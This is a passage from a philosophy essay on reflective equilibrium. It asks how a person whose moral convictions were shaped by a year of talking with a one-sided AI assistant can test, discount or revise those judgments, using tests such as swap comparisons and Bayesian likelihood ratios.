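Lenman thought that a moral judgment should often be able to survive knowledge of where it came from. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, builds a similar idea into an account of autonomy. A person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she developed it would make her disavow it. In his example, a revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because she was kidnapped and tortured, which she has forgotten. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

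Ana need not approve of the history itself. Christman says he might think his upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how he turned out. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes an earlier version of Christman's account, in which the test was whether the person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The two versions can give different results for Ana. She might have objected if she had noticed at the time that the assistant described every patient by remaining years, but she might still accept the rule now after comparing other descriptions. The later version suits starting data better because it lets her find good grounds for a judgment she first acquired in a bad way.

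To apply the test, Ana would read her transcripts, count the cases and arguments the assistant gave her, and ask whether she still stands by the rule and why. She needs these details because a general warning about bias did not help the people who wrote with a biased assistant. She should also set a stricter standard than Christman's, which requires only that she not feel deeply alienated from the trait, as an addict may from a craving. A person can seriously doubt a judgment without feeling alienated from it.

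Reflection can unsettle commitments that are worth keeping. Christman imagines a woman who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering their relationship. Even if she has decided to stay, she may have shaken her partner's trust. Privately reconsidering a commitment can weaken it in a similar way. Ana might drop a sound judgment only because she is embarrassed to have learned it from a chatbot.

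Misses are probably more common. Christman reports evidence that people look for flaws in information that portrays them badly and search their memories selectively. If Ana thinks of herself as independent, she has a motive to conclude that the arguments convinced her. David would endorse his judgment too, because his sect taught him to admire its leaders. Christman tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the reflection itself be free of distorting influences, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little room for questions. An outsider could use this condition to disqualify David's endorsement, but David could hardly do so himself.

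Christman accepts that people know themselves poorly, but he argues that they should still speak for their own values in politics, because their authority to do so does not depend on knowing themselves best. This is a good reason to let Ana take part in a public debate about hospital beds, but it does not make her conviction good evidence.

### Acceptance that serves its source

Williams's critical theory principle deals better with David. A state that claims authority over people, and does not merely overpower them, owes them a justification. But a state can drill people into accepting its power. Williams's principle is that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He thinks this easily covers people who accept racial or sexual hierarchies that disadvantage them.

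Williams admits that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" an acceptance. According to Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Williams thinks it can help to ask whether the people under a government would still have accepted its legitimacy if it had not subjected them to force.

Applying the principle to an AI assistant extends it, because an assistant doesn't coerce its users. The reasoning still seems to hold, because if something can make people approve of it whatever its merits, their approval is no evidence of those merits. Ana would first ask who benefits if she accepts a judgment, and whether the same party led her to it. If so, she would ask whether she would probably have accepted it without that party's influence. Suppose her assistant persuaded her that hospitals should let AI systems allocate beds. She should not count this conviction as a considered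 judgment unless she has grounds for it that do not depend on the assistant.

The test would wrongly flag her trust in AI as distorted if the assistant had produced that trust by showing her public records in which AI systems predicted survival better than doctors did. She could have checked that evidence herself. The test also misses any distortion that benefits nobody, such as Ben's. It hardly applies to the life-years rule, unless the company behind the assistant has some interest in which patients get beds.

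### Restating both sides without help

Ana can check for one-sided selection by closing the app and writing down her reasons for the rule, followed by the best case against it. She should then show the case against it to someone who favours lotteries and ask whether he would make the same case. Suppose, as before, that there are ten good considerations, five on each side. If she can produce all five in favour of the rule but only the objection about survival estimates, she has learned that four objections are missing. This does not show that the rule is wrong, and she can find the gap without knowing whether the rule is right.

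This test uses some of the abilities that Hills counts as moral understanding, but adds the opposing case. Ana must do it unaided because an assistant could fill four gaps in seconds without showing her they were there. If she asked the same assistant for the opposing case, it might leave out the same objections again.

People who judge well but explain themselves badly will fail this test. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is afraid of being a burden, and rightly take this into account, without being able to explain why. The test also makes little sense where there is no serious opposing case. Nobody should have to produce a good defence of torturing children for fun before her opposition to it counts as a considered judgment.

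Someone who argues fluently may pass this test even though the reasons she lists did not influence her judgment. She may also know an objection without having thought about it. If Ana can recite that the rule passes over disabled patients but has never imagined being one, she knows little more than the wording of that objection. Writing the opposing case could also change her opinion for bad reasons, because people may infer what they think from what they have written. She should therefore record her judgment before she starts writing.

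### Judging again after time away

Some influences wear off if a person leaves a subject alone. Ana could stop discussing hospital beds with the assistant for a month and then judge a set of new cases, since she might remember her verdicts on old ones. She should also judge some unrelated moral cases twice. If she changes her mind about 10 percent of those, she can conclude little from a similar amount of change in her judgments about beds.

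This test is good at catching a passing mood, or a point that seemed important only because she had just read it. It misses anything that lasts, such as the shifts Lyu and colleagues still found after two weeks. A longer break may remove more, since most of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded some months later. But Ana's conviction comes from a year of conversations, and nobody has measured how quickly such a conviction fades.

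Good reasons also lose their effect over time, because people forget them. If Ana becomes less sure of the rule and cannot remember why she accepted it, she should look up the argument before deciding the change was an improvement.

### Judging the same case in different words

If Ana judges a case on its merits, a change in wording alone should not change her verdict. She can test this by judging the same two patients from several descriptions that contain the same facts but emphasise different ones. The facts must stay the same because a new one, such as that one patient has waited nine hours, could reasonably change her verdict.

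A strict version of this test would exclude every judgment that changes with the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, provide strong evidence that this excludes too much. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. One problem described two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. The first would save 200 of them, and the second had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read a version that gave the number who would die instead of the number who would be saved.

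Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the first problem they saw was worded in terms of people dying, compared with 32 percent when it was worded in terms of people being saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent. Since the two groups of philosophers should have been much alike, at least 47 percent (79 minus 32) would probably have answered differently with the other wording. The strict test would therefore exclude around half of the philosophers' judgments about these problems, and perhaps more.

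The order of cases also mattered. Some participants judged the switch version of the trolley problem together with a bridge version, in which someone pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar. They gave the two cases the same moral rating 24 percent of the time when the switch case came first, and 45 percent when it came second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. In the trolley cases, these participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they had stable opinions about them before the study, were no less affected. Some of these groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and 15 seconds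 is a short time for reflection. But *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later guest post on Daily Nous, says that other research has confirmed the findings.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that some of these shifts are reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", and "400 will die" could mean "at least 400", in which case the two descriptions do not offer the same choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, partly because experts should know that the numbers are meant to be exact. They allow that the shifts may be rational for some other reason. If so, the strict test would mistake reasonable shifts for distortions even in the cases that seem to suit it best.

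The study also suggests how an assistant's choice of cases could affect a person's principles. Instead of the bridge case, some participants saw one in which someone uses a lever to open a trapdoor and drop a person in front of the boxcar. Of the philosophers who had seen the trapdoor case, 32 percent said that harming one person to help others is morally better if done face to face, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen the push. However, the order of the cases had no clear effect on whether philosophers accepted a principle against using someone's death as a means, although it did in the researchers' 2012 study.

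Tests that reword a case miss distortion most badly when someone applies a rule mechanically. If Ana converts every description into years of life, her verdicts will never change with the wording. Stable verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a judgment is undistorted. It is more informative to compare how often Ana and other people change their verdicts on the same cases, and to see which kinds of case change hers.

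### Calibration without an answer key

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, describes reflective equilibrium as ordinary scientific procedure under a new name. Scientists build a theory to fit their observations, explain away some awkward observations as noise or interference, and change the theory when they can't plausibly do this. Their trust in the theory should depend partly on how sure they are of the observations, so Cummins wants philosophers to calibrate their intuitions.

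According to Irikefe, Cummins wants an answer key that needs no calibration, does not rely on philosophical intuitions, and does not consist of cases on which everyone already agrees. Cummins thinks only a complete theory of the subject could provide such a key, and anyone who had that theory would no longer need intuitions. Ethics has no independent standard, so nobody can look up whether the life-years rule is correct.

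Cummins concludes that philosophical intuition is useless, but eyesight and the telescope in his own example would also fail his standard. Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, points out that Galileo's contemporaries could check the telescope only on earthly objects such as towers. Opponents could therefore object that it might behave differently when pointed at the moon. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues have proposed a less demanding standard called extrapolative calibration, and Irikefe argues that philosophical intuitions can meet it.

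Ana's equivalent of the towers would be cases whose answers are hardly disputed. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a hospital must not send a patient to the back of the queue because people of his race tend to die younger. If Ana now thinks it may, because doing so would save more life-years in total, her judgment has probably become worse. Cummins sees no point in testing people on cases where everyone, including the person tested, already agrees. But after a year of exposure, Ana needs to find out whether she still agrees.

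The test will wrongly indicate distortion when the assistant has freed a user from a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. It will also miss distortions that affect only cases harder than the ones it uses.

One can also find errors without knowing the right answer. If two scales give different weights for the same parcel, at least one is wrong, whatever the parcel actually weighs.

### The swap test

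A swap test applies the same idea to assistants. Researchers randomly assign similar people to assistants that lean in opposite directions, then compare the participants' later judgments. Lyu and colleagues did this with their rule-based and consequence-based assistants.

Suppose that 78 percent of people accept the life-years rule after using an assistant that favours it, and 48 percent accept it after using one that favours lotteries. A simple model assumes that both assistants are equally strong. Each of them fixes the verdict of a share *s* of its users, who adopt whatever it favours. The remaining users, a share of 1 − *s*, judge as they would have done anyway, and a proportion *q* of them accept the rule. This gives

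$$0.78 = s + (1-s)q, \qquad 0.48 = (1-s)q$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *s* = 0.30. Exposure determines the verdicts of 30 percent of users, and about 69 percent of the others accept the rule (0.48 divided by 0.70).

The next step is to work out how much a user's acceptance of the rule still counts as evidence. Suppose that unexposed people accept a rule of this kind with probability 0.8 if it is correct and 0.4 if it is not. These are averages over many rules, so the figure for any one rule may lie between them. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 2, which means that an unexposed person's acceptance doubles the odds that the rule is correct. For someone who has used the assistant that favours the rule, the ratio is

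$$\frac{s + (1-s)\times 0.8}{s + (1-s)\times 0.4} = \frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.86}{0.58} \approx 1.5$$

The 0.3 appears in both the numerator and the denominator because exposure has fixed the verdicts of that share of users, who accept the rule whether or not it is correct. The 0.7 is the share who still judge for themselves, accepting the rule with probability 0.8 if it is correct and 0.4 if it is not. Someone who starts out undecided should raise her confidence in the rule from 50 to 67 percent when an unexposed person accepts it, but only to about 60 percent when an exposed person does. The earlier example about theory contamination assumed how many of Ana's verdicts the framework settled, but a swap test can be used to estimate such a figure from data.

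The estimate depends on assuming that the two assistants influence users equally strongly. Suppose a third group used no assistant, and 60 percent of them accept the rule. The life-years assistant would then have fixed 45 percent of its users' verdicts and the lottery assistant only 20 percent, since 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6 is 0.78 and 0.80 × 0.6 is 0.48. The estimate is also uncertain because of sample size. With 100 people in each group, the 30-point gap has a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, so the likelihood ratio under the equal-strength model could be from about 1.35 to 1.66.

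The result describes a group and cannot show whether exposure determined Ana's verdict. Of every 100 users, 78 accept the rule after using the life-years assistant, and exposure determined the verdicts of 30 of those 78, or about 38 percent. If Ana were typical of the 78, she would more likely than not be judging for herself. Her hesitation a year ago makes this less likely, and her hospital work since then may make it more likely.

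The swap test also counts persuasion by good arguments as fixing. Suppose the life-years assistant gave its users a sound argument that was new to them, and the lottery assistant left it out. People who accepted the rule because of this argument would increase *s*, even though their judgments may have improved. Researchers could reduce these false alarms by giving both groups all the considerations at the end and asking for their verdicts again. If the gap fell from 30 points to 10, most of the original gap would have come from considerations people had not heard. *s* would then be 0.10, and the likelihood ratio would rise back to about 1.8.

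The test misses any influence the two assistants have in common. If one argued for the rule and the other against it, but both described patients only by their remaining years, that framing could affect every user without producing a gap between the groups.

Ana could try a rough version at home by discussing hospital beds for a month with an assistant that she has told to favour lotteries. If she changes her mind easily, she held her original view weakly. But she would already have spent a year with the first assistant, and whichever assistant she spoke to last might influence her more. She would therefore learn more about how easily she changes her mind than about what she would have believed otherwise.

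### Asking people with less exposure

The judgments of people who have not used AI systems for moral questions can reveal a framing that all the assistants share. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, proposes taking judgments about cases from the general public for a similar reason. Philosophers know which verdict supports which theory, some have a professional stake in the answer, and a principle they have internalised may influence their verdicts without their noticing.

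Baderin borrows Christopher Hitchcock's comparison with scientists, who often have independent coders classify their observations so that nobody who wants a particular result can influence the classification. The public can similarly judge philosophers' cases, and less-exposed people could judge Ana's. If they disagreed with her, she would have a reason to ask what in her own position might explain it. If they agreed, that would be reassuring because, as Catherine Elgin argues, people's experiences differ, so a shared conviction has probably survived more challenges than an idiosyncratic one.

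Ana should ask these people about particular patients rather than the life-years rule itself. Baderin cites a study by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols in which participants rejected the principle that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents. But when participants were given a concrete case of two people who performed differently only because of their natural talents, they tended to think the more talented one deserved more. People who have never considered the life-years rule may have no settled view of it, but they can still say which of two patients should get a bed. Each should answer alone, before any discussion, and with the same medical facts Ana has.

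People less exposed to AI may be wrong where Ana is right, as her family was wrong about patients with alcoholic liver disease. People who avoid AI systems may also differ from users in age, education or religion, so a disagreement between the two groups may not be due to exposure. Baderin doesn't treat the public's verdict as final either, and would let a philosopher keep a theory that conflicts with some popular judgments.

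The comparison misses influences that have already spread. Ana's sister has never used the assistant, but she got the life-years rule from Ana. If many people learn their morality partly from relatives, colleagues and newspapers that rely on similar assistants, they will seem independent of those assistants when they are not.

### An ordered procedure

The cases of Ben, David and Clara show why one test is not enough. The swap comparison would compare Ben and David with similar people who had a different hypnotist or sect, and the less-exposed comparison would use similar people who had none.

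| Test | Ben (should fail) | David (should fail) | Clara (should pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement after learning the history | Probably fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| Acceptance that serves its source | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Restating both sides | May pass | Fails | Probably passes |
| Time away | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Rewording | Passes | Probably passes | May fail |
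| Swap test | Fails | Fails | May fail |
| Less-exposed people | May fail | Fails | May fail |

Only the swap test reliably catches both Ben and David, and it may catch Clara too. Ana would do better to use each test to learn something specific about a judgment, and adjust how much she trusts it, than to exclude every judgment that fails any test. That would exclude far too much. If five tests each wrongly flag 20 percent of sound judgments, and do so independently, 67 percent of sound judgments will fail at least one.

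The order matters because some tests spoil others. Once Ana has read her transcripts, for example, she can no longer find out which objections she would have remembered. A reasonable order is:

1. Write down the judgment, how widely it applies and how confident she is.
2. Restate the reasons for it and the best opposing case without help, and have an opponent check the latter.
3. After at least a month without discussing the subject with the assistant, judge new cases in more than one wording, including some undisputed cases.
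4. Compare her verdicts with those of less-exposed people who have judged the same cases.
5. Read the transcripts to see what the assistant left out, and ask whether anyone who influenced her benefits from the judgment.
6. Consider the missing reasons, cases and descriptions, and decide whether she still stands by the judgment and on what grounds.
7. Use the results of any swap tests on similar people to adjust how much the judgment counts as evidence.

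In a hypothetical run of the test, Ana first writes that the patient who would gain more years of life should always get the bed, and that she is 90 percent confident. She gives five reasons for the rule and one against it. A nurse who favours lotteries tells her that she left out four serious objections, including the one about disabled patients.

A month later, the nurse gives Ana 20 new pairs of patients, each in two wordings. In 10 pairs, the patients differ greatly in age and little else. Ana chooses the younger patient in both wordings for 9 of these. In the other 10 pairs, the patients also differ in disability, need or waiting time. She chooses the younger patient both times in 3 of these pairs, chooses the older one both times in 2, and changes her verdict between wordings in 5. She still rejects sending a patient to the back of the queue because of his race.

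Six hospital workers who have never discussed such cases with an AI system judge the same pairs. On average, they choose the younger patient in 8 of the simple pairs and change their verdict in 2 of the complicated ones. Ana's choices are therefore close to theirs on the simple pairs, but she changes her verdict much more often on the complicated ones. In her transcripts, 90 of the 100 cases the assistant showed her were simple, which may explain the difference. Ana finds no sign that the company profits from the rule.

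Ana then considers the four missing objections and spends several afternoons talking with older and disabled patients. She decides that she can't defend the rule where one patient has fewer years left because of a disability, so it fails as a general rule. She still thinks the younger patient should get the bed when the two differ greatly in age and in little else, because he has had less chance to live, and she now has better grounds for this narrower judgment than before. If a swap test on similar judgments gave the figures above, she should let this judgment raise the odds of a principle by a factor of about 1.5, not 2.

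The procedure doesn't favour opponents of the rule. If Ana had considered the same objections, stated them to the nurse's satisfaction, become steadier on the complicated cases and still accepted the general rule, her conviction would have passed, even if it was wrong. The procedure takes weeks, so she should save it for judgments that carry a lot of weight in her moral thinking.

### Testing with the same judgment

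One objection is that Ana carries out this procedure with a mind the assistant has already influenced. She decides which omissions are serious, whether the nurse's objections are sound and whether to stand by the rule at the end. If the assistant taught her to see everything except life-years as sentimental, she may hear all four objections and dismiss them. Christman requires that the reflection itself be free of distortion, but this requirement does not tell Ana whether hers is. He also concedes that he must refine the condition, because everyone's reflection is systematically distorted.

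Some of the steps hardly depend on Ana's moral judgment. Counting the simple cases among the 100 and comparing her verdicts on two wordings take arithmetic. The nurse decides whether Ana has stated the opposing case fairly, and the hospital workers give their own verdicts. A year of talk about hospital beds could have damaged her sense of what matters in allocating them without affecting these steps.

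Ana can also question her judgments one at a time, just as Christman asks people to reflect on a single trait without trying to step outside themselves altogether. If the assistant has influenced only what she thinks about hospital beds, she can examine the life-years rule using her views about disability, fairness and broken promises. Irikefe's reply to Cummins applies here too. An optician tests a patient's eyes with her own, and the test is still useful because the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

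The objection is stronger if the assistant has influenced most of a person's moral views. Suppose three tests each have a 40 percent chance of missing a distortion. If they miss independently, all three will miss it only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If all three rely on the same faulty judgment, they may miss it together 40 percent of the time, and the second and third tests add nothing. A person who uses an assistant for every kind of moral question should therefore give more weight to the steps that other people carry out, and less to the fact that she still endorses her judgment at the end.

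Other people will not help Ana much if they have all learned from similar assistants. She could then turn to judgments that people recorded before such assistants existed, such as old hospital ethics committee minutes or interviews with patients. These people had their own prejudices, and some of their medical facts will be out of date. But no AI system influenced their judgments, so a framing that today's assistants share should stand out by comparison.

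## Excluding suspect judgments or revising them later

Once some of these tests have made Ana's life-years rule suspect, she has to decide what to do with it. She could leave it out of her starting data (exclusion). She could admit it like any other judgment and give it up during reflection if it turns out to have too little support (later revision). Or she could admit it but give it less weight than her other judgments (discounting). The choice matters because the three policies don't always lead her to the same principles.

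### Leaving the judgment out

Rawls's filter excludes suspect judgments from the start. The best argument for this is that if Ana admits the life-years rule, she will already half accept a principle of maximising life-years when she considers any later objection to it. Exclusion also demands little of her, since she needs to know only that she formed the judgment in bad conditions, not that it is mistaken.

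But the filter needs a justification. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, mention an objection going back to Norman Daniels that some of Rawls's filters beg moral questions. For example, Rawls excludes judgments that people make when they are upset, but someone might think that a person who watches cruelty without being upset has failed to understand it. A filter against AI influence has the same problem as the ban on unjustified judgments, because Ana would need a theory of which influences disqualify a judgment before she had begun to reflect.

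Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, suggests that if research showed that some kind of influence makes moral judgments unreliable, people could add it to the distortions that Rawls's definition excludes. A filter against one-sided assistants would then come from earlier reflection, and Ana would apply it the next time she reflects. This seems right, but exclusion then has to wait for the evidence, so Ana could not have justified the filter before anyone had studied how assistants affect people's judgments.

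Excluding a judgment can also be a pretence, because the person may still believe it. David Lewis warned that our opinions are not in equilibrium if our theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose Ana crosses the rule off her list and builds a theory without it, but back on the ward she still finds it obvious that the younger patient should get the bed. Her theory then conflicts with what she believes, even though it agrees with her list.

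### Admitting the judgment and correcting it

Supporters of later revision take Lewis's warning seriously. They let Ana start from what she actually thinks and rely on reflection to correct it. T. M. Scanlon notes that part of the method is learning more about our judgments. This can include learning what caused them.

Tersman explains how a cause can count against a judgment. A debunking explanation, in his sense, explains a piece of evidence without implying that the claim it supports is true or even likely. His example is the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme in 1986. Palme's widow picked Christer Pettersson out of a line-up, and a court convicted him mainly on her testimony. But before the line-up she had heard that the suspect was a homeless alcoholic. The other men in the line-up were police officers, and as a social worker she knew the signs of alcoholism. The appeal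 court acquitted Pettersson. What she had heard could explain why she picked him whether or not he was guilty, so her choice was no longer good evidence, though this did not show that he was innocent.

Ana can treat her conviction in the same way, in four steps:

1. She adopts a psychological theory, for instance that long use of an assistant with a steady leaning moves people's moral judgments towards that leaning, whichever way it goes.
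2. She finds that the theory applies to her, because her transcripts show the leaning and she was undecided before she began.
3. She accepts that a judgment is poor evidence if something would have produced it whatever its merits.
4. She gives the life-years rule less weight, and checks which principles still fit her remaining judgments.

She can object at any step. She might doubt that the experiments apply to a year of ordinary use, or point out that she learned good reasons from the assistant. She would then be arguing about the theory, which is what the method is designed for. If she accepts all four steps, she can no longer cite her conviction as a reason to believe the rule, though she has no new reason to reject it.

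The theory in the first step enters her reflection as a background theory. According to Tersman, Daniels would not have called it one, because he thought that counting purely empirical theories as background theories would presuppose that moral claims can be reduced to non-moral ones. Tersman replies that the label does not matter, since a person can use the finding to revise her idea of a considered judgment. Beisbart and Brun go further and make such theories central to the method. They think a reflective equilibrium should include theories of when, and to what extent, intuition, memory, testimony and other sources of commitments are credible. Each of these theories needs its own justification, which they think also comes from reflective equilibrium. Nobody has a complete theory of this kind about AI assistants, though the experiments on persuasion provide parts of one.

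The usual objection to revising judgments later is "garbage in, garbage out". If Ana starts with bad judgments, the method may only organise them. Beisbart and Brun reply that no account of justification can turn arbitrary starting points into sensible results, but that wide reflective equilibrium can correct a good deal of error. Ana has reason to revise a judgment if it conflicts with her other judgments, if they don't sufficiently support it, if a background theory contradicts it, or if a theory of its source discredits it. Beisbart and Brun also point out that a person with bad enough judgments may never reach equilibrium, in which case the method has not justified anything.

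But debunking can remove too much. Singer suspects that many common intuitions about abortion and euthanasia are a legacy of Christianity. Tersman answers that Christianity may also explain a principle important to utilitarians like Singer, that one person's good matters no more than another's. Early Christians taught people to love those outside their own family, tribe and faith, which helped their religion spread through the Roman Empire. Someone who debunks Ana's rule has to be just as careful, because a nurse's sense that the sickest patient comes first may owe as much to her training as Ana's rule owes to the assistant. By the parity argument, the background theory cannot discredit a judgment merely because somebody else helped to produce it, so it has to explain why some influences are worse than others.

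### The charge that the method is empty

Singer had a more general objection to later revision. He agreed that a wide enough reflective equilibrium could include his criticisms of intuition, and he had no objection to a version that allowed people to reject all their ordinary moral beliefs. But he thought the method would then be "close to vacuous", because the judgments a theory is supposed to match would be so changeable that they could do little to determine its final shape. In his view, the method either defers too much to intuitions or is no longer distinctive.

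Ana's case illustrates the complaint. She asks whether she may use the life-years rule as evidence. The method's instruction is to consider all the relevant arguments, including any about the assistant's influence, and then decide, which she could have worked out for herself.

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Scanlon says this charge is "largely correct" but less damaging than it sounds. The method allows all possible sources of justification to compete, but it rules out the view that we can pick out some class of judgments or principles in advance as justified on another basis. It also rules out the view that we should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process. So under this method, Ana can't treat the life-years rule as beyond question, and a critic can't discard all AI-shaped judgments as a class if they otherwise qualify as considered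 judgments.

Tersman adds that Singer is looking for the wrong kind of content. Reflective equilibrium is a theory about how people justify moral claims, so it need not exclude any particular moral theory, and a utilitarian can use it to defend utilitarianism. It does exclude some views about justification, such as the particularist view that moral beliefs can be justified without general principles. Beisbart and Brun compare reflective equilibrium to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Philosophers don't usually call reliabilism empty because it doesn't list the reliable processes.

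Singer also needs some intuitions. He suggests separating people's immediate emotional responses from their more reasoned conclusions and trusting the conclusions, such as the judgment that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium partly by examining Singer's method in *Practical Ethics*. Singer's distinction would guide Ana poorly. The life-years rule looks like a reasoned conclusion, and her unease about passing over a frightened 70-year-old looks like an emotional response, so she would keep the judgment that came from the assistant and distrust the one that may be her own.

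Although these replies show that the method has some content, they don't fully answer Singer's complaint. Under Scanlon's reply, Ana must not ignore the evidence about her assistant, but the reply doesn't specify how much that evidence should count.

### When one assistant supplies everything

Revising a suspect judgment later can work only if something else Ana believes can count against it. Daniels's independence constraint is meant to ensure this by requiring that background theories not rest on the same judgments as the principles they support.

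The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how someone can count the same conviction twice. A person is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts this as a principle of justice. She then defends the principle with two background theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together, the theories support her principle. But if she believes the second theory only because of her original conviction, she has counted that conviction twice, and the theories give it no further support.

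Critics have called the constraint harmful or unnecessary. D. W. Haslett thought it would encourage people to hold some judgments back from the search for principles so they could use them later to support a background theory. Knight answers that it doesn't, because it only forbids using the same judgment for both purposes. Michael DePaul thought anyone who deliberately rigged her background theories to fit her moral judgments would not be following the method anyway. That is true, but a person can count a judgment twice without meaning to.

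Ana could obey the constraint and still get no independent support. Suppose she judges that several younger patients should get beds before older ones, and adopts the principle of maximising life-years. She defends the principle with a theory that hospitals exist to produce as many years of life as possible. She bases this theory on different judgments, about vaccination budgets and road safety, so she uses no judgment twice. But the assistant gave her the principle, the theory and the verdicts about beds, and it also discussed vaccination and road safety with her in terms of life-years. If it had favoured lotteries, her principle, her theory and both sets of judgments would probably have changed together.

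Suppose Ana starts out undecided about the principle. If her verdicts about beds double the odds in its favour, and an independent theory doubles them again, the odds become 4 to 1. If the theory comes from the same leaning as the verdicts and has no other support, it adds nothing, and the odds stay at 2 to 1. If that leaning also had nothing to do with the principle's merits, the verdicts add nothing either, and Ana should still be undecided.

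Daniels's constraint fails here because it compares judgments and not their sources. A stricter version would require the judgments supporting a background theory to come from a different source than those supporting the principle. Ana could meet this requirement by learning what hospitals are for from nurses, patients and the law. The stricter version also explains why a psychological theory of AI influence is suitable to use against her rule, provided she does not get the theory from her assistant. The theory rests on measurements of other people, so Ana's opinions about hospital beds had no part in producing it.

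### Letting the judgment count for less

Excluding a judgment and admitting it fully are both crude options if an assistant is only partly responsible for it. Catherine Elgin's account of reflective equilibrium suggests a middle option, because she holds that "initially tenable commitments have a presumption in their favor". A person should not give them up without a reason, but even a consideration that was not initially tenable can sometimes dislodge them. Presumptions can vary in strength, so Ana could give the life-years rule a weaker presumption than a judgment with a better history.

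Beisbart and Brun offer a related reason for discounting. They hold that the credibility a judgment has apart from its fit with other judgments comes in degrees. If the assistant's influence has lowered the credibility of Ana's rule without destroying it, discounting describes the situation better than either alternative. Their account also allows judgments she forms later, such as what she comes to think after a week of talking with older patients, to have credibility of their own. This is an advantage over views that give special standing only to initial judgments, since Ana's may include the assistant's.

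The difficulty is to find the right discount. Ana has no natural unit for the weight of a moral judgment, and someone who likes the rule may decide that it deserves only a small reduction. The swap test can help. In the earlier example, an unexposed person's acceptance of a rule multiplied the odds in its favour by 2, and an exposed person's by about 1.5. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying odds, so we can compare their strength by taking logarithms:

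$$\frac{\log 1.5}{\log 2} \approx 0.58$$

On this measure, the exposed person's judgment should count a little over half as much. But given the sampling error in that example, the factor could be anywhere from 1.35 to 1.66, which gives weights from 0.43 to 0.73. Whether this range matters depends on Ana's other beliefs.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model for calculating where a set of starting judgments leads. It represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences, with their negations and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict one another indirectly. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from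 them.

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three standards. Account measures how well the theory's content matches her current commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness measures how far her current commitments respect the ones she started with. The achievement function, *Z*, is a weighted average of the three. With the weights used in the paper's main examples, it is

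$$Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F$$

where

$$A = 1-\left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^2, \qquad S = 1-\left(\frac{p-1}{c}\right)^2, \qquad F = 1-\left(\frac{f}{N}\right)^2$$

*N* is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one. The penalty *a* is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that she has not accepted. *p* is the number of principles and *c* the number of sentences in the theory's content. The penalty *f* is 1 for each initial commitment that she has dropped or now denies. Adding new commitments does not reduce faithfulness. Because of the squares, a small mismatch lowers the score only slightly, and each further mismatch lowers it by more than the last.

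The best states are those with the highest *Z*. Beisbart and colleagues call such a state a reflective equilibrium if its theory and commitments are consistent with each other, and a full one if the commitments match the theory's content exactly. To look for a best state, the model first chooses the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. *Z* never falls during this process, and the process always stops. It reached a best state in 95 percent of 500 runs with random starting commitments and in 88 percent of 500 runs with random weights.

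Two pairs of examples in the paper bear on whether to exclude suspect judgments or revise them later. In the first pair, one person starts with three commitments that all follow from a single principle, and another starts with the same three plus a fourth that conflicts with one of them. Both end up with the principle and the original three commitments, so it makes no difference whether the second person excludes the fourth at the start or drops it later. In the second pair, a person's commitments are evenly divided between two rival principles, so there are two equally good end states. Reversing a single commitment leaves only one. If an assistant had shaped that commitment, its influence would have settled the outcome.

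### Ana's rule in the model

An invented example with a pool of five sentences shows when the choice of policy changes Ana's end state. Two of the sentences are principles, the life-years rule and a rival rule that the sickest patient always gets the bed. The other three are verdicts on three cases, each with a younger patient who would gain more years and an older patient who is sicker. In every case, the younger patient gets the bed under the life-years rule and the older one gets it under the sickest-first rule.

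Ana starts with four commitments. One is the life-years rule, which is suspect. The other three are verdicts that the tests gave her no reason to doubt. She favours the younger patient in case 1 and the older patient in cases 2 and 3, but is less sure about case 3.

The published model treats all commitments alike, but Beisbart and colleagues say weights would be easy to add. To keep the arithmetic short, this example adds them only to faithfulness. The verdicts on cases 1 and 2 have weight 1, the verdict on case 3 has weight 0.5, and the life-years rule has weight *w*. Giving up a commitment adds its weight to *f*.

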